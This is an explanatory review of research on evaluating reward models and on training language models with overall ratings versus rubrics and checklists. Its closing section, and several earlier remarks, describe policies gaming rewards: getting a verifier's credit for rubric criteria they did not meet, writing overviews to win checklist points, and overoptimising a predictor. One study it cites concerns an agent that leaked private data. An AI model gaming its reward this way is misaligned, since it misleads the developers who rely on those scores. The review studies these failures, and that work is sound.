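*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a predictor's accuracy determines how well it trains a policy. If it did, developers could pick the predictor with the best test score. The paper used ten predictors that started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained on the same pairs, but with different shares of the labels flipped. Each predictor took a turn as the judge while the other nine acted as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings.

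For each pairing, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

(score after training on the copy − starting score) / (score after training on the judge − starting score)

The judge supplies all three scores. The copy's accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.64 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. More accurate predictors tended to train better policies, but predictors with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

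Purely random errors would not produce that spread. Suppose true quality and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier best-of-n example. A predictor with accuracy a then achieves this share of the possible gain:

cos(π(1 − a))

A predictor would deliver 95% of the gain at 90% accuracy, 71% at 75% and 45% at 65%. Every predictor with the same accuracy would do equally well, and more selection would never make the answers worse. Wen and colleagues derived a similar curve but found predictors that fell far from it. When the predictor trained on unflipped labels was the judge, its scores hardly dropped under heavy selection. When the judge was instead the predictor trained with 15% of labels flipped, scores eventually dropped for nearly every copy, including copies of similar accuracy.

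Part of the problem is that accuracy gives every pair the same weight. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by the judge's score and measured accuracy on different parts of the range. The most informative measure was accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones for best-of-n, and very good answers from middling ones for PPO. PPO probably differs because it pushes the policy further, so the predictor has to be right about the answers near the top. A test set full of obvious failures would not measure accuracy on those answers.

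Matching the subject of the test to the subject of the task helped only with best-of-n. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with maths results under best-of-n, but at only 0.15 under PPO. PPO trains on all kinds of prompts at once, so errors in one subject may affect the others.

These ten predictors differ only in how many randomly flipped labels they were trained on. A predictor trained on forum votes and one trained on a checklist would differ in more systematic ways, so accuracy might be an even poorer guide to which one produces the better model.

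### Why an accurate predictor can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of a predictor's scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy gives the correct arrival time for the train question with probability p and a wrong time otherwise. In the simplest case, training raises the log-odds of the correct answer at a rate of

p(1 − p) × (score of correct answer − score of wrong answer)

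With p = 0.5, the rate is 0.25 when the gap is 1 point and 0.0025 when the gap is 0.01 points. Both predictors rank the answers perfectly, but a model trained on the second learns a hundred times more slowly.

Multiplying the second predictor's scores by 100 would solve this, and developers commonly rescale scores anyway. But rescaling doesn't help if the predictor uses most of its range on answers the policy never produces. For example, it might give gibberish a score of 0 and every sensible answer a score between 0.99 and 1. A decent policy produces only sensible answers, so the scores of its answers would differ by at most 0.01.

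Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the predictor's scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove three results.

The first is a limit on how fast training can raise the average reward. The time needed for a fixed increase is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. This applies to the true reward as well as the predicted one. Training that starts slowly could speed up later, so the proof also shows that low variance keeps the rate of change from growing quickly.

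The second result is that training a policy on a perfectly accurate predictor can be arbitrarily slow, while training it on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. Training can be fast if the inaccurate predictor scores one good answer far above all the others, because the policy then moves towards that answer and the order of the rest hardly matters.

The third result is that the best predictor depends on the policy. For example, one predictor might reward only good answer A, and another only good answer B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first predictor and barely at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite habits. The proofs of the second and third results use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and the proofs of all three results assume exact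 calculations and very small training steps.

The same argument applies to checkable criteria. If a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward variance is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of answers that pass. The variance is 0.25 when half the answers pass, about 0.001 when one in a thousand passes, and zero when all pass. Even with a flawless checker, a policy can therefore learn slowly from problems that are much too hard or too easy for it. It might learn faster on the hard ones from a rating that gives some credit to near misses, even if that rating is less accurate.

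For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five predictors on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate predictor with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained predictors, the low-variance predictor and the true reward, all rescaled for comparison.

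| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained only on policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Predictor trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with gaps squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

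Training on the squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate predictors. Early on, training on a learned predictor raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on a learned predictor, though, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations cover only the five trained predictors and the squeezed reward, which was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance by design. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

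In a second experiment with four public predictors and several policies, the best predictor depended on the policy, as the theory allows. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised the predictor's own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. So either low variance or low accuracy can ruin training. Variance doesn't matter in best-of-n selection, because the user gets the top-scoring answer however small its lead.

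### New policies and old predictors

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons so that their predictor would stay accurate as the policy changed. Such a predictor may work only for the policy it was trained alongside. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing finished predictors and using them to train new agents from scratch.

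One experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varied how long the original agent trained while the predictor was learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps. The number of comparisons stayed the same, and the labels came from a simulated rater with access to the true reward. Longer training made the original agents better but the new agents worse.

The likely reason is that a well-trained agent mostly produces good running, so the comparisons are between one good run and another. They contain little information about how to get from flailing to running. The original agent no longer needed that information, but a new agent does because it starts by flailing.

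A predictor can also fail in situations its training data rarely covers. In a small grid world with two rooms, the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room, so the original agents rarely went outside and the predictor had little data about the outer room. Its scores there were close to arbitrary, and some were very high. New agents trained on a single predictor sometimes earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five predictors, the wrongly high scores shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The environments are all very simple, and in the grid worlds, training the original agent for longer didn't make the problem noticeably worse.

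*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results with rewards corrected using human feedback. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than it had during the repair.

### Nine predictors and 12,190 votes

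Developers who download a public predictor apply a frozen predictor to a policy whose outputs it was not trained on, as McKinney and colleagues did. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine such predictors in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and had people judge the results.

Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each predictor picked its top-scoring answer as the winner, and one of the other answers was used as the loser. DPO training on these pairs produced nine new models. The researchers then put the models on Chatbot Arena for six days, where users compared answers without knowing which model had written them.

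The table compares the resulting Arena scores with each predictor's average accuracy on five tests with verified answers.

| Predictor | Accuracy on verified answers | Arena score of trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *No further training* | | *1178* |
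| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Training on four of the nine predictors did not improve the model. These were popular predictors with high scores on RewardBench, and among them, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse outcomes. The best result was a modest 38-point lead over the original model, which means winning about 55% of votes against it.

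Frick and colleagues also measured how often each predictor agreed with 16,038 earlier Arena votes. This agreement rate predicted the outcome better than accuracy on verified answers did, which is evidence against the idea that checkable judgements better indicate how useful a predictor is.

But the outcome was itself an Arena vote, and most of the training prompts came from Arena too, so we should expect agreement with Arena users to help predict what Arena users would like. When Frick and colleagues corrected the final scores for style, the correlations with human preferences fell slightly and those with correctness didn't change. So some of the advantage, though apparently only a little, came from a shared taste for length and formatting.

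The experiment also has only nine predictors, which makes its correlations imprecise. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the outcome, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.60 for accuracy on verified answers, and leaving out Athene-RM-70B alone reduces that to about 0.33. The experiment also compares ways of testing predictors, not ways of training them, so it can't show whether votes or verified answers make better training data.

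A predictor's weakest area was more informative than its average. Frick and colleagues divided the Arena votes into categories such as coding, maths, and easy and hard prompts. When they used scores near the bottom of each predictor's range, the correlation with the outcome reached 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category.

Random errors alone wouldn't make the weakest category so important. By the cosine formula, a predictor with 65% accuracy everywhere achieves 45% of the possible gain, and one with 75% accuracy on half the prompts and 55% on the rest achieves 43%. The weakest category matters much more if the errors there are systematic, because picking the best of 16 answers then repeatedly selects for the same fault, such as padding, and the policy learns to repeat it on every prompt of that kind. That could easily lose more votes than small improvements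 elsewhere would gain. The rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is too small to mean much by itself, but most of the other measures showed the same pattern, which is better evidence.

DPO may also have made accuracy look more useful than it would be in reinforcement learning. The predictors' scores only determined which answer in each pair was preferred, so a predictor with tiny gaps between its scores could train a model just as well as one with large gaps.

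### When selection and reinforcement learning disagree

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-n selection directly with reinforcement learning. Their paper is also on the ICLR 2026 site as *RewardEval*, with the same abstract except for the benchmark's name.

In the best-of-n test, 113 predictors each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early version of the Tulu 3 model. A predictor's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. Seventeen of the predictors then provided the reward for training the same model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on the tasks used to judge the results.

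| Predictors | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on a Tulu model, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

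The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared. Among the first nine predictors, a gap of 19 points on RewardBench 2 made almost no difference to PPO results, and the weakest predictor produced a slightly better policy than the strongest. This may be partly because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline.

The Llama-based predictors were the best at choosing between finished answers but among the worst for PPO. The one with the highest RewardBench 2 score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. This is surprising because the Tulu and Llama Instruct models share a base model. Weakening the drift penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause, and they tested only one policy. Low reward variance could explain the poor PPO results, since a predictor that gives clearly different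 scores to one model's answers may give similar scores to another's.

Malik and colleagues also ran both of Frick's tests on these predictors, so the comparison can be repeated with best-of-16 results as the outcome instead of votes. Six of the seven best-of-16 tasks have answers that a program can check. Without the three predictors trained on flipped labels, the best-of-16 results have a correlation of 0.88 with agreement with Arena users and 0.85 with accuracy on verified answers. Most of the advantage of human preferences disappears, but accuracy on verified answers still isn't the better predictor, even though the outcome mostly measures correctness.

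With PPO, both correlations are negative (−0.29 and −0.72), because the Llama-based predictors did well on both tests but the policies trained on them were poor. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring predictor's recipe to their own model instead of using the predictor itself.

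## Training on overall ratings compared with training on explicit criteria

Several groups have tested whether explicit criteria train better models than overall ratings by training the same policy on each signal. The policies trained on criteria have usually performed better. In most of the recent experiments, though, a language model supplied both the overall ratings and the judgements on criteria, and the tests were often very similar to the criteria.

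### Rules and error labels

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was an early attempt to train on explicit rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, such as not offering medical advice, and asked people to try to make the chatbot break one rule at a time. The researchers trained one model to estimate whether an answer broke a given rule and others to predict people's overall preferences, and they used both kinds of score to train Sparrow. People who tried to trick the finished chatbot got it to break a rule 8% of the time.

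Wu and colleagues compared narrow human judgements with overall ones in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Workers marked where long answers were irrelevant, false or incomplete, and the researchers trained a separate predictor for each type of error. The same pool of workers also compared whole answers, which took them about as long. Policies trained on the marked errors made fewer errors of every type than policies trained on the comparisons. However, the experiment favoured the marked errors, because they allowed the policy to be penalised at the sentence at fault and because the final evaluation counted the same types of error.

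*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, uses short statements that a language model can confirm or reject, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgemental". The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(x, y)

where r is the score from a predictor trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is the probability that statement i is true of the answer, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose an apology earns 1 point and judgemental language costs 3. A refusal that very probably apologises (0.9) and probably lectures the user (0.8) then gets an adjustment of 0.9 − 2.4 = −1.5 points. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to a small set of ranked examples. On a measure that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, their model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The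 rules and the measure come from the same safety policy, so this is mainly evidence that rules teach a model to follow those rules.

### From criteria to a reward

Rubrics extend the idea to criteria written for a single prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps long and short rubrics on the same scale. The reward for matching a known answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

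The rubric for the train question gave 5 points for the right time, 3 for including the new time in the message, and 1 each for an apology and brevity. An answer that gives the correct time, 17:25, but leaves it out of a short, apologetic message to the sister scores (5 + 0 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.7. An answer that gives 17:15 both to the user and in a similarly short, apologetic message should score 0.2. But a careless judge might accept 17:15 as "the new time" and give it 0.5, so even this rubric leaves some room for interpretation.

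A rubric can also give the judge knowledge it lacks. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. The rubric gives the highest weight to recommending about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts). A judge with no medical training could check for this because the criterion contains the answer.

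Developers can also show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up separate judgements. This score is still an overall rating. In the main experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, this method worked better than the weighted sum, and they used it for their most informative comparison.

### What the criteria add and what a reference answer adds

Gunjal and colleagues made this comparison using HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on another 1,000. The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. GPT-4o-mini judged every answer with a single score from 1 to 10.

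| What the judge received with each answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Criteria alone added 8.1 points, a reference answer alone added 7.8, and the two together added 12.0. This is less than the 15.9 points they would add if their effects were independent, so they seem to give the judge some of the same information about what a good answer contains. Researchers who give the reference answer only to the rubric writer, and then compare the result with a plain rating, would attribute all 12 points to the criteria.

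The gain from criteria alone doesn't seem to come mainly from a stronger model passing its knowledge to a weaker judge. The policy scored 32.7% when GPT-4o-mini both wrote the criteria and did the judging, with no reference answer. It still scored 31.9% with criteria from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Deciding in advance what to look for appears to be enough to make the judge's ratings more useful.

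The gain is probably smaller outside HealthBench, where the training prompts come from the same collection as the test and the test uses criteria. In an experiment that used a separate set of medical rubrics, showing the criteria to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, raised the score only from 25.3% to 27.9%. With three Qwen models as judges, the gain was 4.7 points for the smallest, 0.1 for the middle one and 0.8 for the largest. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that doesn't involve criteria, policies trained with rubrics also scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than policies trained on plain ratings.

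The 1.1-point difference between the physicians' criteria and the best model-written ones is too small to interpret, because what seems to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in one of the paper's experiments and 37.2% in another. Removing the labels for each criterion's importance raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. It is also hard to conclude much from this change, but it gives no sign that the labels helped.

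### The same judge with and without a checklist

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with everyday prompts in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, several answers of varying quality to each of 130,000 prompts from real users. The model listed the ways an answer could fail, then turned the list into yes/no questions with weights from 0 to 100. To compare two new answers, it scored each from 0 to 100 on every question and took the weighted average. The researchers then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on these comparisons. In the control run, the 72B model gave each answer one overall score from 0 to 100, using a nearly identical prompt without the checklist.

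Two of the tests in the table measure whether answers follow detailed instructions. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, and InFoBench breaks each instruction into yes/no requirements. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, an AI judge picks which of two answers is better overall.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
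| Judge's overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge's scores on a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward predictor | about 76 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

The model trained on the checklist scored 3.4 points higher on IFEval and 8.0 points higher on InFoBench than the model trained on the overall score. But the overall score was a weak baseline, since training on it made the model worse on all four tests. Compared with the original model, the checklist-trained model scored 1.3 points higher on IFEval and 6.0 points higher on InFoBench.

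The Skywork predictor, which had learned from preference pairs, was a stronger competitor and beat the checklist on both tests that use overall judgements, especially AlpacaEval. Longer answers explain only part of this, because Skywork still led by 41.5 to 37.1 on AlpacaEval after a correction for length. On InFoBench, another preference-trained predictor, ArmoRM, came within 0.6 points of the checklist. A difference this small may not appear again if the models are retested. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated the released models on InFoBench in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and got 81.5 for the checklist-trained model and 76.0 for the starting model. The gain from training hardly changed, but both scores were more than two points lower than in the original evaluation.

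Some of the checklist's advantage came from programs. When a question was exact, such as whether the answer contained the letter R at least three times, a program also checked it, and its result counted as much as the judge's. On FollowBench, another test of instruction following, the share of answers that met every constraint was 70.3% after training on overall scores, 73.8% with a checklist that only the judge scored, and 75.3% when programs also checked the exact questions. The checklist without programs therefore produced about 70% of the gain.

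The checklist also involved many more judgements, because Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores for each question, compared with 25 for the whole answer in the control run. The extra averaging doesn't seem to explain the results on IFEval or InFoBench, where three scores per question worked about as well as 25. It may have contributed to the results on FollowBench, where using fewer scores made the gains less consistent.

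The way the checklist was written also mattered. When the model wrote checklists from the prompts alone, without seeing possible answers, training on them didn't improve IFEval results. Using several broad ratings instead of a checklist also worked less well. In one run, the judge rated every answer for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and training on the average of these ratings produced scores of 74.6 on IFEval and 80.0 on InFoBench. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that four generic criteria, such as being correct and concise, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

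The successful checklists still included one broad question. Early policies had got high checklist scores by writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added the same item to every checklist, asking whether the answer addressed the request directly and suited its context. This item had the maximum weight of 100, so part of the checklist score was close to an overall rating.

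### Whose ratings, and which tests

Policies tend to do best on tests that resemble their training signal. HealthBench, IFEval and InFoBench all score answers against stated requirements, and training on criteria helped most there. Skywork's training on overall preferences helped most on AlpacaEval, which measures overall preference. Better scores on IFEval are a real improvement, because following detailed instructions is valuable in itself, but they don't show which signal produces answers that would leave people better off. GPQA-Diamond is a more neutral test, and the gain there was modest.

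The overall ratings in these experiments also came from models. A model needs only some extra computing time to answer ten more questions about a response, whereas a person has to spend longer on each response or judge fewer of them. People may also answer the extra questions poorly. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most factual errors even though they were looking for them.

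A fair test with people would give two groups of raters the same number of paid hours, one to rate helpfulness and the other to judge criteria. Researchers would train a policy on each set of judgements, and a third group would evaluate both policies' answers without seeing the criteria. Wu and colleagues came closest by collecting both marked errors and comparisons, but their final evaluation used the same error types as their training. Neither Gunjal and colleagues nor Viswanathan and colleagues compared human helpfulness ratings with human judgements on criteria.

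One recent result with human judges favours overall choices. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI agent should repair damage it has caused, such as posting employees' private data in a public channel. They asked 20 people to explain which repair plans they preferred, and turned the explanations into a rubric with eight qualities, including speed, likely success and respect for the user's choices. More than 200 other people then rated pairs of plans on these qualities and chose the better plan in each pair.

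One system was a 0.6-billion-parameter predictor trained on 1,130 of these choices, and the other was GPT-4.1, a far larger model, with the rubric in its prompt. Each system picked one of ten plans for an agent to carry out, and people compared the outcomes on 50 tasks. On a chess-style rating scale, the predictor scored 120 points above the agent without any plan selection, and GPT-4.1 with the rubric scored 75 points above the same baseline. The 45-point difference means people would prefer the predictor's outcome to GPT-4.1's about 56% of the time.

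The comparison was uneven because the predictor learned from more than a thousand human choices that GPT-4.1 never received. The raters had also scored each plan on the rubric, which may have influenced their choices. The reported significance tests compare each system with the unaided agent, so the predictor's lead over the rubric could be due to chance. Still, the explanation that Li and colleagues suggest is plausible. Respect for the user's choices mattered more in scenarios about mental health support, and speed mattered more in scenarios about traffic routing. A predictor can learn such differences from people's choices, while a judge given a rubric without weights has to infer them without that evidence.

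### Criteria learned from preferences

Several methods from 2026 use people's overall choices to work out which criteria matter. In Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), *Support Vector Rubrics*, a language model looks at pairs from HelpSteer3, in which people preferred one answer, and proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred answer from the other. The method collects these in a bank of about a thousand criteria. For each new prompt it selects six, and then compares answers a and b with

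F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ(x, a, b)

Here αᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the prompt, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ is the judge's verdict, from −1.25 to 1.25. Answer a wins if F is positive. Suppose that for the message to the sister, "gives the new time" has a combined weight (αᵢwᵢ) of 0.6 and "sounds warm" has 0.2. If a clearly wins on the time and b clearly wins on warmth, F is 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.5, and a wins. Training adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer win, just as it adjusts the scores of an ordinary reward predictor.

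Sun and colleagues compared this with Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives each answer a single score. The table shows accuracy on pairs of answers. The average covers 12 categories from three standard benchmarks, and the next two columns show two categories from RewardBench 2. RubricBench is a separate set of difficult pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges.

| Method | Average | Safety | Precise instructions | RubricBench |
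|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, single score | 90.3 | 96.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no criteria | 87.0 | 83.3 | 67.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, criteria it wrote itself | 78.5 | 84.4 | 70.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, learned criteria | 87.2 | 72.4 | 81.9 | 82.8 |

The learned criteria barely changed the judge's average, but they raised its accuracy on precise instructions by 14.4 points and lowered it on safety by 10.9. The criteria the judge wrote for itself reduced the average by 8.5 points, so a list of criteria can be worse than none.

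The single-score predictor had its own advantages, including special training data on safety and 26 million preference pairs, compared with about 37,000 for the learned criteria. However, it isn't a good stand-in for human ratings. Liu and colleagues report that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 of its pairs, or about 2%.

On RubricBench, the learned criteria almost matched the score of 83.1 achieved by criteria that people had written for each prompt, but the two sets often succeeded on different pairs. For example, when a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the human criteria required the revised text. The learned criteria did not require the answer to complete the task, so they favoured one with neatly organised suggestions.

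Most of the gain on RubricBench depended on the weights. When Sun and colleagues gave all the selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell from 82.8 to 64.3. The importance labels in *Rubrics as Rewards* didn't make a similar difference, perhaps because a model had assigned them without learning from anyone's preferences. People's overall choices are therefore important to how well the explicit criteria work in *Support Vector Rubrics*. But Sun and colleagues measured only accuracy on pairs of answers and didn't train a policy.

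Xu and colleagues trained policies. Their method uses one model to write criteria for a prompt and another to judge answers by them. Training alternates between the two models and rewards each when the judge's final choice matches the recorded preference. For the question "Is a thumb war violent?", the trained criteria-writing model strictly required answers to discuss thumb wars, which ruled out an answer about armed conflict that another judge had preferred.

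Policies trained with this method averaged 51.7 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compared with 47.9 for policies trained on Skywork's older predictor. But the 47.9 comes from an earlier paper, and other scores have changed by two points when re-evaluated. The criteria may also be less useful to other judges. When Sun and colleagues gave them to GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy on RubricBench was 52.0%, compared with 55.2% without them.

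Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, made a more controlled comparison by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on several rewards. Their method also learns to write and apply criteria from preferences, but it scores each answer separately. Yes/no verdicts often leave two answers tied, which gives the policy nothing to learn from, so the method uses the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for one answer and 0.6 for another, both pass the criterion, but their scores are 0.8 and 0.2.

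| Reward used in training | IFEval, strictest measure | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 36.2 | 56.1 |
| RIFL, another rubric method | 73.8 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
| Skywork's older predictor | 72.3 | 45.6 | 63.0 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 76.2 | 49.3 | 65.4 |

The best rubric method scored 2.4 points higher on average than the preference-trained predictor, but the other rubric method scored 1.1 points lower. How well a method obtains and applies its criteria seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses them. Unlike the checklists, Rubric-ARROW also beat Skywork on AlpacaEval after the correction for length. Without the correction, the two were almost equal, at 50.9 and 50.5. The comparison did not include the newer, much more accurate Skywork predictor.

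Jiang and colleagues also looked for overoptimisation by having each method choose the best of a growing number of answers to each of 100 prompts. The quality of Skywork's choices began to fall when there were more than eight answers to choose from, while Rubric-ARROW's choices stayed close to the best available. A strong language model scored the answers using a rubric, so this test may again have favoured the rubric method. One competing rubric method showed the same decline as Skywork.

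People can also supply the criteria by explaining their choices. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRICH*, start from a weakness of training a judge only on whether it picks the right answer: with two answers to choose from, bad reasoning is right half the time. They used 12,000 preferences with written human critiques and 48,000 without. From the critiques, a model learned to list the key points that a sound judgement should cover, and then produced such lists for the other pairs as well. If a judge picks the right answer, it earns extra reward for its explanation:

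2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of key points it covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. An explanation with three correct points, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67.

Li and colleagues then used the judges to train policies from the same starting model. The policy trained with a judge that had learned only to match preferences scored 83.7 on IFEval, slightly below the starting model's 84.8. The policy trained with the judge that had also learned from critiques scored 87.1. Results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts improved by a little over two points each. Both judges learned from the same preference data, so the critiques added something that the preferences alone had not provided. But the critiques took people extra time to write, and the experiment doesn't show whether spending that time on collecting more preferences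 would have helped as much.

### What laboratories use for which task

Technical reports from 2025 describe combining several reward signals, chosen mainly by whether a task has an answer to check. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists three kinds of reward for general tasks. Fixed rules cover requirements such as format, a model compares answers with a reference where there is one, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores the rest. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek similarly used rules for mathematics, code and logic, and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

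Developers have since started using rubrics for some open-ended tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report describes using programs and tests to score checkable tasks. For other tasks, the model compares pairs of its own answers using general rubrics and human-written rubrics for particular kinds of request. Results from the checkable tasks also help train the model as a judge. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes a judge model that uses a separate rubric for each general prompt, while reasoning and agent tasks still use rule-based rewards.

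Developers still use human preferences, even for tasks where explicit criteria should work well. Zhipu AI's *GLM-4.5* report describes combining rules, a model trained to predict human preferences, and feedback from AI models. For instruction following, Zhipu uses fixed checks, a reward model, and a model that writes critiques. These reports present the mixtures as design choices and don't compare them with alternatives on the same model, so they are better evidence of what developers find practical than of which signal works best.

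## How models exploit explicit and checkable criteria

Training on explicit criteria has often produced better policies than training on a judge's overall scores. But the reward depends on which criteria the verifier marks as met, and a policy can sometimes get the mark without meeting the criterion. If the rubric leaves out something important, a policy can also meet more of the criteria with an answer that is worse overall. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

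### Credit for criteria the answer didn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same rubrics, but their verdicts never affected training. On the Qwen model's answers before this training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of these three on about 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

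Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose an earlier answer to the train question got rubric credit only for brevity. The verifier now also credits the right time (5 points), the new time in the message (3) and an apology (1). The message reads "Sorry, running late!", so all three judges reject the criterion about the new time. The exploitation rate is therefore 3 of the 9 newly credited points, or 33%. The measure is conservative because the rate would be zero if even one judge had accepted that criterion.

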